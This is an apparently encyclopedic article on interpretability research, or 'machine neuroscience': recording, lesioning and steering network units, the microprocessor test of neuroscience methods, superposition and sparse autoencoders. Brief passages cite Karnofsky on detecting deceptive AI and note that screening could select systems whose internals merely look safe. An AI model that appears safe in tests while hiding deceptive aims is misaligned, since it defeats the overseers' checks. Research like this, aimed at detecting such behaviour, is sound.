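# Machine neuroscience: studying the internal states of neural networks

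## What machine neuroscience is and what it tries to explain

Machine neuroscience is the experimental study of an artificial neural network's internal states, and it tries to explain how they produce the network's behaviour. An artificial neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it, often billions of them, until its outputs come close to the desired ones. Nobody writes the method the finished network uses. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compared this to growing tomatoes, where the gardener waters and weeds but still does not know how the plant works.

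Researchers in machine neuroscience record a network's internal activity while it works, silence some parts, stimulate others, and observe how the output changes. Lindsay (2023), a neuroscientist, describes an aim that applies to both brains and networks, which is to find out how a change in neural circuits or activity produces a given change in behaviour. The practice goes back at least to the mid-2010s, when Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* described computer scientists who catalogued the responses of single units and removed pieces of a network to see how the rest compensated.

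Neuroscientists who study language have no animal to experiment on, since no other species has human language. Evelina Fedorenko, writing in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), therefore treats language models as a candidate model organism. She proposes, for instance, damaging circuits in a model and comparing the effects with those seen in patients with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. AI safety researchers study internal states because these could help distinguish a system that is safe from one that only appears safe in tests.

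### The names in use

No paper appears to have founded a field called "machine neuroscience", and the people who do this work use other names for it.

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) use "inner interpretability" for research that explains a network's capabilities by its internal components, operations and representations, as distinct from research that traces an output to properties of the input or the training data. The journal publisher Frontiers has a collection of articles titled *Artificial Neuroscience*, with a submission deadline in May 2026, that covers behavioural tests and energy-efficient AI as well as internal mechanisms.

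In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky used "digital neuroscience" to mean reading an AI system's aims directly from its "digital brain" instead of inferring them from its behavior. He thought that if transformative AI were less than a decade away, researchers would have roughly even odds of developing a basic version that could show whether a system is behaving deceptively. He also warned that developers who discard every system with alarming internals may end up selecting systems whose internals merely look safe.

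At a workshop in March 2023, Lindsay proposed the term "neural systems understanding" for a merger of AI research, neuroscience and related sciences of mind (The Transmitter, *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?*). "NeuroAI" is broader still. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) makes eight proposals, one of which is to use neuroscience methods to examine the internals of AI systems. Most of the others use the brain as a guide to building better AI. The field closest to machine neuroscience is mechanistic interpretability, which Olah compares to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*.

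### Neurons, layers and directions

An artificial neuron, or unit, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and turns the total into a single output called its activation. A common rule for the last step is to leave a positive total unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with every input. Experimenters use the term "internal state" to mean a network's activations.

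Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before. AlexNet, an image classifier often studied in the 2010s, has over 60 million weights. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (Yang and Wang, 2020) introduces the mathematics, with working code.

Today's language models are transformers, a network design that handles text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through its layers and produces one new token at the end; Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* describes the loop that repeats this until a reply is complete. At every token position the model keeps one long list of numbers, a vector, known as the residual stream. Each layer reads from that vector and adds its own result to it:

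new state = old state + what the layer contributes.

Some parts of a layer bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and others work on one position at a time. Because everything passes through the residual stream, it is a convenient place to record and alter the network's activity.

A concept may correspond to a direction in activation space, which is a particular mixture of many units, rather than to a single unit. Suppose a layer has only two units and represents "this text is French" along the direction (0.8, 0.6). An experimenter reads the concept by multiplying each activation by the matching number and adding the results. The state (4, 3) gives 3.2 + 1.8 = 5, a strong reading, while the state (3, −4) gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The first unit hardly differs between the two states, so an experimenter who watched only that unit would miss the difference. An experimenter can also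 stimulate the concept by adding a multiple of (0.8, 0.6) to the state, which pushes the network towards "French".

A 2020 paper from OpenAI's interpretability team made three claims, including that features correspond to directions and that weights join features into circuits. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* treats the paper as a foundation of that field but notes that its claims were speculative. Much of the later work starts by assuming they are true.

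### What counts as an explanation

Thompson argues in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that disputes over whether neural networks can explain anything about brains are largely disputes over what would count as scientific progress. The same is true of disputes over how to explain the networks themselves. A researcher may want to know where a computation takes place, which steps it consists of, or why the system performs it, and answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

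Explanations of a system are usually sorted into three levels, following the vision scientist David Marr. The computational level describes what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level describes the representations it uses and the steps it takes, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the levels with addition on a cash register. A very small neural network can also illustrate them.

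Suppose the network adds two digits from 0 to 9. It has twenty input units, ten for each digit. In each group of ten, only the unit for the given digit is on, with an activation of 1. It has nineteen output units, one for each possible sum from 0 to 18, and the most active one gives the answer. The complete computational description is that the network maps two digits to their sum. It could do this by at least two methods.

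One version is a lookup table with 100 hidden units between input and output, one for each pair of digits. The unit for "3, then 5" has a weight of 1 from each of its two input units and a constant of −1. It is active only when both digits are present (1 + 1 − 1 = 1), and it feeds the output unit for 8.

The other version is a number line. It has one hidden unit, and the weight from each input unit equals the digit it stands for. The digits 3 and 5 therefore produce an activation h of 8. Each output unit k computes 2kh − k², which is largest when k equals h. With h = 8, output unit 8 reaches 64, and units 7 and 9 reach 63.

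Both versions get all 100 sums right, so no test of their answers can tell them apart. Experiments on the inside can:

- Silence the hidden unit for "3, then 5" in the lookup table, and the network has no answer to 3 + 5 while the other 99 sums stay correct.
- Silence the hidden unit of the number line, and the network answers 0 to everything.
- Raise that same unit by 1, and the network answers 9 to 3 + 5. Every other sum also goes up by one, except 9 + 9, since no output unit stands for 19.

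The two versions differ at the algorithmic level. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) divides that level's work into semantic interpretation, which asks what representations a model has learned, and algorithmic interpretation, which asks what operations it performs on them. In the number line the representation is a magnitude and the operation is accumulation. The implementation level is then the list of units and weights. (A chip lies beneath them, but researchers seldom need to go that far down.)

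A second account of explanation in the philosophy of science fits laboratory work more closely. In a classic version, published by Peter Machamer and colleagues in 2000, an explanation of a phenomenon identifies the parts involved, what each part does, and how the parts are organized in space and time to produce the phenomenon. For the number line, the parts are the input units, the hidden unit and the output units. Each input unit passes on a value, the hidden unit adds the values, and each output unit compares the total with its own number. The organization is the order of these steps and the convergence of both digits on the one hidden unit.

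Vilas and colleagues object that many studies find a component with a causal effect on behaviour and call the result a mechanism without explaining what the component does. For example, if a researcher silenced the hidden unit and every sum except 0 + 0 failed, the experiment would show that the unit is necessary for addition, but not that it holds the total. To show the practical consequences, they cite work on factual recall in a GPT model. Researchers had located layers that carry a fact, but intervening on those layers turned out not to be a reliable way to edit it. Similarly, neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits take part in speech processing, but they came to understand the role of each structure only after proposing a sequence of computational steps for the circuit to perform.

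### The borrowed methods

Most experiments in the field adapt one of six techniques.

| Method in neuroscience | Counterpart in a network | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Single-unit recording | Log one unit's activation over many inputs | Which inputs the unit responds to |
| Decoding | Train a probe, a simple classifier, on activations | Whether the activity carries a given piece of information |
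| Functional localizer | Compare responses to two sets of inputs | Which units respond more to one set |
| Lesion | Silence or remove units (ablation) | Whether a behaviour depends on them |
| Stimulation | Add a chosen vector to the activations (steering) | Whether that change in activity alters behaviour |
| Representational similarity analysis | The same analysis, on activations | Whether two systems treat the same stimuli as alike |

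Several of these methods have well-documented origins in neuroscience. Neuroscientists were training classifiers on brain activity in the early 2000s, and several groups applied the idea to artificial networks around 2016, according to *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021). *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls the linear probe essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, an established method for brain scans. Similarity analysis also began with measurements of human brain activity. It measures how similarly one system responds to each pair of stimuli, does the same for the other system, and then checks whether the two tables of similarities match. The method can compare a brain with a network because the two systems' units do not need to correspond.

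The first three techniques rely on observation alone, which can mislead. Neuroscientists have long debated whether there are "grandmother cells", neurons that respond only to one particular person. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) traces the same debate through artificial networks, from "cat neurons" in vision models to a "Golden Gate Bridge feature" in a language model. According to The Transmitter, Lindsay's team tested the idea in a network trained on images and found that some units did respond only to certain objects. But when the team followed the flow of information, it found that these units had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to identify things. Probes have a similar weakness, because a successful probe suggests that the network could use the information but doesn't show that it does.

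Researchers use lesions and stimulation to test for causes. Katharina Dobs, a psychologist at the University of Giessen, and her colleagues trained one network of more than 100 million parameters to recognize 450 kinds of object and the faces of 1,700 celebrities. They then disabled parts of it. Some lesions impaired only face recognition, and others impaired only object recognition, while a lesion in an early layer impaired both equally. Dobs and her colleagues concluded that separate machinery for faces can arise from training alone, with no inborn face area. This is stronger evidence than a recording could give because it links particular units to a particular failure, though it doesn't show how those units work.

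### Easier than a brain, and harder

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, lists the advantages of studying a neural network over studying a brain. A neuroscientist can record from only a limited number of neurons, has limited choice over which ones, and can present only so many stimuli. A researcher studying a network can store every unit's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and the units stay the same between experiments. The researcher can also see every connection, including its strength and sign, which a map of a brain's connections would not show, and can easily silence a unit or set it to a chosen value. Different laboratories can study the same network, whereas no two animals have the same neurons. For example, Olah and his collaborators all know unit 447 in one layer of the image network InceptionV1 as a car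 detector.

Two other items on Olah's list have aged less well or need qualification. He estimated that early vision in InceptionV1 involves only about 1,000 distinct neurons, because the network reuses the same weights across the image, compared with about 150 million in the first visual area of the human brain. A person could study all 1,000, but InceptionV1 is a fairly small image classifier, and current language models are far bigger. The other item is feature visualization, in which a program starts from random noise and alters it step by step until it strongly activates a chosen unit. Olah values it as evidence of cause, since whatever appears in the final image is there because it raised the unit's activation. But the recognizable pictures depend on an added constraint that keeps the image natural-looking, as Olah acknowledges. Jason Yosinski found that without this constraint, many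 units in AlexNet respond most strongly to images that look like static to a person.

All of these advantages also presuppose access to the weights. For a model whose developer keeps them private, outsiders can study only its behaviour.

The most obvious difficulty is size. A modern language model has hundreds of billions of parameters, as TechSpot notes, which is thousands of times AlexNet's 60 million. Yosinski doubted that anyone could claim to understand even AlexNet without some grasp of its parameters. Recording everything in a modern model produces more data than people can inspect, so researchers have to decide in advance what to look for.

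In a brain, anatomy helps with that decision. Evolution and the need to save energy have shaped it, and *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* points out that long or widespread computations use more energy, which favours keeping them concentrated. Regions also have fairly consistent specialities, so a neuron's location is a clue to its function. Language models, however, reflect neither brain anatomy nor evolutionary pressures, and The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* observes that scientists must therefore first discover what the models compute. They may well have specialized parts, as Dobs's network did, but the experimenter has to find them from scratch in each model. Language models also have no clinical record, so *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) proposes comparing the errors of damaged models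 with 150 years of observations on patients whose language broke down after brain injury.

Researchers are not certain which parts of a network to examine. If networks store more features than they have neurons, in overlapping directions, then the single neuron is the wrong unit of analysis, even though it seems the natural choice. Even a complete list of parts may explain little, as neuroscientists have found. Many hoped that mapping the brain's connections would lead to explanations of cognition, but a critic quoted by Vilas and colleagues says these projects "overpromised and underdelivered". Vilas and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a circuit rarely corresponds one-to-one with a cognitive function, and that nobody can search so large a space without assumptions about what is in it. Researchers who study neural networks already have the full wiring diagram that the brain-mapping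 projects sought, but they still face both problems.

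## Testing neuroscience's methods on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists can seldom check whether their methods give the right answer, because nobody knows in full how any brain works. They can, however, test those methods on a machine with a design that engineers already understand. Yuri Lazebnik suggested something like this in 2002, when he imagined biologists shooting metal particles at identical radios to learn which damaged parts went with which faults. In Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), a fictional neuropsychologist gathers a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer. She picks out the few with a faulty picture and finds that their damage overlaps at the video card. She concludes that the card is necessary for video, which is true but does not explain how the computer works.

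*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested neuroscience's methods on a simulated MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. On his project page, *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the goal as exposing deficiencies in the "understanding" gained by applying current analysis methods to very large datasets.

### The chip and its wiring

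An earlier team had stripped the casing from several chips with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections. They produced a wiring diagram of 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and a simulator that reproduces the state of each one. Jonas and Kording used the simulator to run ten seconds each of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so each one only started up and drew its first few hundred frames.

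Engineers can say what a correct explanation of this chip looks like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch other parts on or off. An arithmetic unit may then add two numbers held in registers (small stores inside the chip), and the processor may write the result back to memory. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. A successful method should lead a researcher towards some part of this description.

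Analyzing the wiring diagram gave mixed results. Jonas and Kording had already used a clustering program on the region around three of the registers. The program was designed to find cell types in maps of the brain's connections. One cluster held transistors that store a value between ticks of the chip's clock. Two others held mostly inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and another controlled transfers between the registers and a shared data line. The clusters therefore matched real roles in the chip. But a biologist would have taken them for different types of cell, and the chip has only one physical type of transistor. The clusters also weren't enough for anyone to work out that the chip executes instructions.

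### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game affected | 1,565 |
| One game stopped | 186 |
| Two games stopped | 200 |
| All three games stopped | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

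The 186 transistors in the second row implement simple operations that any program can use, so they are not specialized for one behaviour. But a researcher who saw the same pattern in a brain, with damage to one spot abolishing one behaviour and sparing two others, might well conclude that the spot was specialized for the behaviour that was lost.

A made-up example shows how the error arises. The chip adds binary numbers column by column, carrying a 1 to the next column when necessary. Suppose that forcing a certain transistor on blocks the carry from the fourth column to the fifth. If Donkey Kong has to add 9 and 8 while it starts up, it needs that carry and fails. If the other two games add only small numbers such as 2 and 3 at that stage, they start normally. The lesion has stopped only Donkey Kong, but the transistor helps with addition, so a fourth game that needed the same carry would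 also fail.

The same caution applies to the 1,565 transistors whose loss had no effect. They are unnecessary for bringing the three programs to their first frame, but some could be essential a minute into play. The result of a lesion experiment depends on which behaviours the experimenter compares.

### What the recordings showed

To imitate recordings from neurons, Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a "spike". They then plotted how often each transistor spiked against the brightness of the pixel that the game had just displayed. A few transistors spiked much more often at certain brightness levels, with curves like those that neuroscientists publish for visual neurons. None of the five examples they show is directly involved in setting the brightness. Jonas and Kording suggest that both the spiking and the brightness changed as the game moved from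 one stage to another.

They next looked for coordination among 64 transistors during the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders. Most pairs were very weakly correlated, but the transistors were strongly coordinated as a group. Shuffling the data greatly changed how many transistors spiked together, which would not happen if each acted independently. Brains show the same combination of weak pairwise correlation and strong overall coordination, and neuroscientists often take it as a clue to how neurons interact, but the chip produces it with very simple interactions.

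Averaging the activity over areas of the chip gave signals that resembled local field potentials, the summed electrical activity that an electrode picks up from a patch of brain tissue. Different areas had different rhythms, and power fell with frequency roughly as it does in brains. These rhythms are by-products of the chip's computation, whereas some neuroscientists treat similar rhythms in the brain as a means of communication between regions.

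A further analysis of these area signals used Granger causality, a statistical test of whether the past of one signal helps to predict another. The results can be checked against the chip's design. The test correctly detected that the decoder influences the status bits and that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it also wrongly indicated communication between two independent parts of the decoder during Donkey Kong, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall.

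Finally, Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six underlying signals and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One of the six followed the chip's clock, another the opposite phase of the clock, and a third the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. The method therefore recovered real variables without prior information about them, although Jonas and Kording chose the number six by hand because it gave the most interpretable result. A researcher who had only these variables would know that the chip keeps time and uses memory, but not what it does with them.

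### Is the chip a fair test?

The obvious objection is that a chip is not a brain, and Jonas and Kording agree that one should be sceptical about generalizing. Neurons are analogue, noisy and slow, they work in parallel, and they typically have several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. Some methods may therefore work better on brains. Tuning curves might, since neurons in the same brain area may do more closely related work than neighbouring transistors. But many of the differences should make the chip easier to study. It is small and deterministic, and an experimenter can record or alter anything in it. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether they form a hierarchy as the chip's do.

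Neuroscience's methods found tuning curves, rhythms and correlations in the microprocessor that look much like published findings about brains, but these patterns revealed very little about how the chip computes. Finding similar patterns in a brain or a neural network is therefore not enough to show that a researcher understands it. However, the experiment cannot establish that the methods fail on brains.

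Brains also have more redundancy than the chip. A fault in any one of 1,560 transistors, about 44% of the total, stopped all three games, whereas most animals can lose one neuron without any visible effect. The chip's lesion counts are therefore a poor guide to what lesions will do in other systems. But redundancy makes lesions harder to interpret, because damage to an important part may have no visible effect if another part takes over. It also gives no reason to infer that a part is specialized for a behaviour because the behaviour is lost when the part is damaged.

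The complaint that the behaviours were poorly chosen is more serious. A video game uses many of the chip's functions at once, so a failed game does little to show which function was lost. *Neuroscience needs behavior* calls the chip study's result "sobering" and asks whether examining processors is the best way to understand the processes behind behaviour. Jonas and Kording accept much of the complaint about their choice of behaviours. They write that the lesions could have been more meaningful if they had made the chip repeat one arithmetic operation. They add that neuroscientists face the same problem, since it is extremely hard to find a behaviour that uses only one function of the brain.

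Researchers who study artificial networks are better placed here. They can give a network thousands of inputs that differ in only one respect, or train a small network on a single task. But they still need some idea of which function to isolate. As Jonas and Kording note, someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one.

### Artificial networks as the test bed

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposed that neuroscientists test their tools on trained networks rather than microprocessors. A network allows any recording or intervention, as a chip does, but its units add up weighted inputs roughly as neurons do, which transistors do not. Some trained networks also predict activity in the visual cortex of primates. Lindsay requires only that the network's data satisfy the tool's assumptions, not that the network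 work like a brain, just as one tool can apply to two species that solve a task in different ways. Her proposal therefore holds despite Marc Coutanche's objection in The Transmitter that scientists should reserve the term "model organism" for biological systems, which share an evolutionary history.

Her test has three steps. A researcher uses the tool to form a hypothesis about how the network works, derives a prediction from it, and runs an experiment that could prove the hypothesis wrong. In the number-line network described earlier, for example, a recording would suggest that the hidden unit holds the total, and raising that unit by 1 would test this hypothesis.

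Lindsay prefers to test tools on networks whose mechanism nobody knows in advance, whereas the chip was attractive because its design was known. A researcher who already has the answer may credit the tool with finding it. Test cases designed by hand also tend to contain the tidy mechanisms that people expect, and trained networks may use others. These are good reasons, but a known mechanism lets researchers check what a tool missed. Jonas and Kording could see that the Granger analysis had missed a connection only because they had the design. Under Lindsay's procedure, a confirmed prediction shows that a hypothesis is right about one experiment, but it doesn't reveal what the tool overlooked. Because the two kinds of test catch different errors, a tool should pass both.

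Some of neuroscience's tools have already done badly on artificial networks. Lindsay cites several studies which found that the sharpness of single units' preferences matters much less to performance than neuroscientists had assumed, and that strong preferences can go with worse performance. She also cites a 2019 study of recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves. In that study, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that representational similarity analysis was sensitive to features of a network unrelated to its function, while an analysis of how the activity changed over time gave more consistent results.

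### Do the same failures await in networks?

*Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter, makes a broader argument about how neuroscience and machine learning have been adopting each other's methods. Its author is probably Samuel Gershman, a Harvard psychology professor, since rakaar's reading notes in *causality, prediction in neuro, ai* credit him with the same argument. The essay appears to date from 2025 or 2026, because it describes the weakness of neuroscience's tools on simple computing circuits as known for "nearly a decade", most likely a reference to the chip study.

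The author first distinguishes prediction from explanation. The drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine, and it can also cause headaches. A program could use the headaches to predict who will improve. But patients who take a painkiller for the headache still improve, so the headache is not part of the cause. A causal explanation identifies the relations that persist under such interventions, and researchers can find them only by intervening on the parts of a system.

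Machine-learning researchers now apply neuroscience's methods to neural networks, and the author expects them to meet the same obstacles, because complex systems are hard to understand with these tools. The evidence comes largely from studies of networks themselves. The number of lesions needed for a complete account can grow exponentially with the number of units, and interventions can lead researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part. Methods that compress activity into a few dimensions, like the one Jonas and Kording used, can summarize a network well on familiar data but fail on new data.

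These results are a reason for caution more than despair. The exponential amount of work is a worst case, and a trained network may be far easier to analyse. Some failures in studying brains also come from poor access, which is not a problem in a network whose weights are available. The failure on new data is a more practical concern, and researchers can guard against it by testing an explanation on inputs unlike those used to develop it.

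### When a measure moves from brains to transformers

A measure can work well in brains and still have no clear meaning in a language model. For example, *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (Ugail and Howard, 2026) takes two measures that help distinguish waking brains from unconscious ones and applies them to GPT-2-medium, a small language model with 345 million parameters.

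The first measure, H, describes how long fluctuations persist. A value of 0.5 means that they have no memory, and waking brains usually lie between about 0.6 and 0.8. Ugail and Howard converted H into a score:

score = exp(−(H − 0.7)² / (2 × 0.15²)).

An H of 0.7, a value typical of a waking brain, earns the full score of 1, while 0.5 and 0.9 both earn about 0.41. Ugail and Howard acknowledge that they had no principled way to set this target for a transformer. The second measure, M, is metastability, or how much the synchrony between recording sites varies over time. Their index is the average of the H score and M, after each is standardized across all trials.

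They recorded 128 channels while the model generated 256 tokens, with 15 trials in each of five conditions.

| Condition | H | M | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that ask for reasoning | 0.721 | 0.041 | 0.411 |
| Prompts that ask for repetition | 0.672 | 0.039 | −0.575 |
| Reasoning prompts, very random choice of tokens | 0.691 | 0.040 | −0.194 |
| Reasoning prompts, most attention heads removed from the last four layers | 0.722 | 0.039 | 0.167 |
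| Reasoning prompts, noise added to the weights of the last four layers | 0.717 | 0.040 | 0.191 |

(Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens.)

Reasoning prompts scored highest, as Ugail and Howard had predicted, but only the difference between reasoning and the very random condition remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The t value they report for reasoning against repetition, 2.48, is also inconsistent with their means and standard errors, which imply about 7.9.

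The design makes the index even harder to interpret. Ugail and Howard damaged the last four of 24 layers but recorded from earlier ones, so the damage could affect the recordings only by changing the words that the model generated and then processed as input. When they used only the two earliest recording sites, the model with missing heads scored 0.444 and the intact one 0.196. The index may simply reflect differences in rhythm and vocabulary between text that repeats one word and an essay. Ugail and Howard propose comparing prompts whose outputs are equally unpredictable, which would help separate the two explanations.

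In people, researchers could check these measures against independent evidence that someone was awake or under anaesthesia. GPT-2 has no equivalent state. The nearest substitute would be success at a task, but Ugail and Howard have not yet shown that the index is related to it. They did not test whether the model's answers to the reasoning prompts contained any sound reasoning.

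## Recording single neurons: the unit that responded to cats and cars

Jonas and Kording's tuning curves for transistors imitate the simplest measurement in neuroscience, recording from one cell while varying the stimulus. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported cells in the cat visual cortex that fired most for a bar of light at one angle, and less as the bar turned away from it. A cell's tuning curve plots its response against a property such as this angle, and the stimulus at the peak is its preferred stimulus. Researchers later took the same approach to image networks. They found one neuron that seemed to have two unrelated preferred stimuli, and partly because of it, much of the field came to believe that single neurons were the wrong thing to study.

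The neuron, labeled 4e:55, belongs to InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image classifier, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI described it in 2020, in the paper that made the case for features and circuits. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a 2023 explainer, quotes their description of "one neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic.

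### Finding out what a neuron responds to

Photographs differ in many ways, so researchers can't vary them along one scale as Hubel and Wiesel varied the angle of a bar. Instead, researchers run a large collection of photographs through the network and rank them by how strongly each one activates the neuron. For 4e:55, photographs of cats and cars both ranked near the top. But cat faces have fur, whiskers, two eyes and a pointed outline, and the ranking doesn't show which of these activate the neuron.

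Olah and his colleagues tried to narrow this down by using feature visualization to synthesize images that strongly activated the neuron. The images for 4e:55 contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They concluded that the neuron responded to each of these separately, rather than to a subtle feature that cats and cars share.

However, a preferred image can mislead. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) gives the example of a neuron that responds to random noise, like television static. A program that searches for the best image for this neuron may produce a plain grey square, which is the average of all such noise images but doesn't look like any of them.

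The weights provide a check that needs no images. If a researcher already knows what the units in the previous layer respond to, the weights show which of them excite a neuron, which inhibit it, and from which part of the image. Olah and his colleagues found that window detectors excite InceptionV1's car detector from the upper part of its field of view, and wheel detectors excite it from the lower part. They also followed the weights leading out of the car detector and found that the car feature appeared to spread into a set of neurons in the next layer that otherwise responded to dogs.

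The debate over grandmother cells is about how much one neuron can represent by itself. If a neuron fired only for one person, its activity would be enough to identify that person. But 4e:55 fires for both cats and cars, so later layers have to combine its activity with that of other neurons to distinguish the two. Even a neuron with one clear preference may matter little to the network. Leavitt and Morcos cite a language network where researchers had found a "sentiment neuron" that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When another team silenced it, the network remained almost as good at detecting sentiment.

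### Superposition

Superposition became the prevailing explanation for polysemantic neurons. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping directions. Researchers at Anthropic worked out the theory in very small networks in 2022.

A simple example has three features, A, B and C, and only two units, whose activations may be negative. Each feature has a direction of length 1, and the directions are 120 degrees apart:

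A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

The network's state is the sum of the directions of the features that are present. A later layer reads each feature as in the earlier "French" example. The overlap between any two directions is the cosine of 120 degrees, or −0.5, so when only A is present, the readings for B and C are −0.5 instead of 0. A threshold that sets negative readings to zero removes this interference.

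| Features present | State | Readings for A, B, C | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when only one feature is present. When two are present, each comes out at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only for features that are rarely active together. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then only about 1% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each is present in half of inputs, 57% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one.

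In this example, the first unit goes up for A and down for B and C, while the second goes up for B and down for C. An experimenter who recorded either unit alone would find a mixture of features, even though each feature has a clear direction.

With more features, the interference gets harder to remove. The 2023 explainer describes five concepts stored in two neurons, with their directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by +0.31, so the threshold has to rise from zero to 0.31. The explainer warns that a network might mistake "dog" and "heart" together for "apple". This happens if apple's direction lies between the other two, because the reading for apple is then 0.62, while the readings for dog and heart are 0.19 each.

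### Separating the features with a sparse autoencoder

If superposition is right, researchers have to work out the feature directions from recordings. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train for this purpose. For each recorded list of activations x, it computes a set of strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative. Each strength belongs to one direction, d₁, d₂ and so on, in a dictionary that usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activations from the dictionary:

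x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the autoencoder to make the following total as small as possible:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, which keeps the dictionary faithful to the recorded activity. The second is a sparsity penalty, which increases with every entry in use, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each state from only a few entries. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty. The directions must also have a fixed length, since otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

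In the example with three features, the state for B is (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary with entries along the axes of the two units can rebuild this state with strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37λ. A dictionary that contains B's own direction needs only one entry, with a strength of 1 and a penalty of λ. Both dictionaries rebuild the state exactly, so only the penalty favours the true feature.

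The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. For one feature with a true strength of 1 and an estimated strength of f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the autoencoder gives a strength of 0.9.

In 2023 Anthropic researchers used this method on a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model and found more than 4,000 features. Later work on larger models was less encouraging. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams got different features from the same model, and that a feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious text. For practical tasks such as lie detection, the features generally did no better than simpler methods.

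### Cammarata's rereading

Nick Cammarata argues in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers never needed to untangle the neurons. He labels the essay a "working hypothesis". Cammarata works at the AI company Goodfire and co-authored the 2020 paper on the cat-and-car neuron.

He returned to the familiar grid of images for 4e:55 and asked what single feature they might share. His answer was a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Round shapes inhibit it. According to Head Topics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

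Cammarata also rejects the earlier interpretation that the car feature, which seemed to spread into dog neurons, was stored there in superposition. If it were, some later neuron should read that combination of neurons to recover the car. He says that none does, and that he knows of no published second circuit with the right structure.

He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to respond to inputs related to those it already detects. One language neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its inputs were unrelated.

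His retraining experiments are better evidence than the V shape. When he first studied InceptionV1, he found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He has since retrained it with architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. The model's size and training data stayed the same, but 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easily interpretable. The mixture disappeared without any extra neurons, so a shortage of neurons can't be the whole explanation for it.

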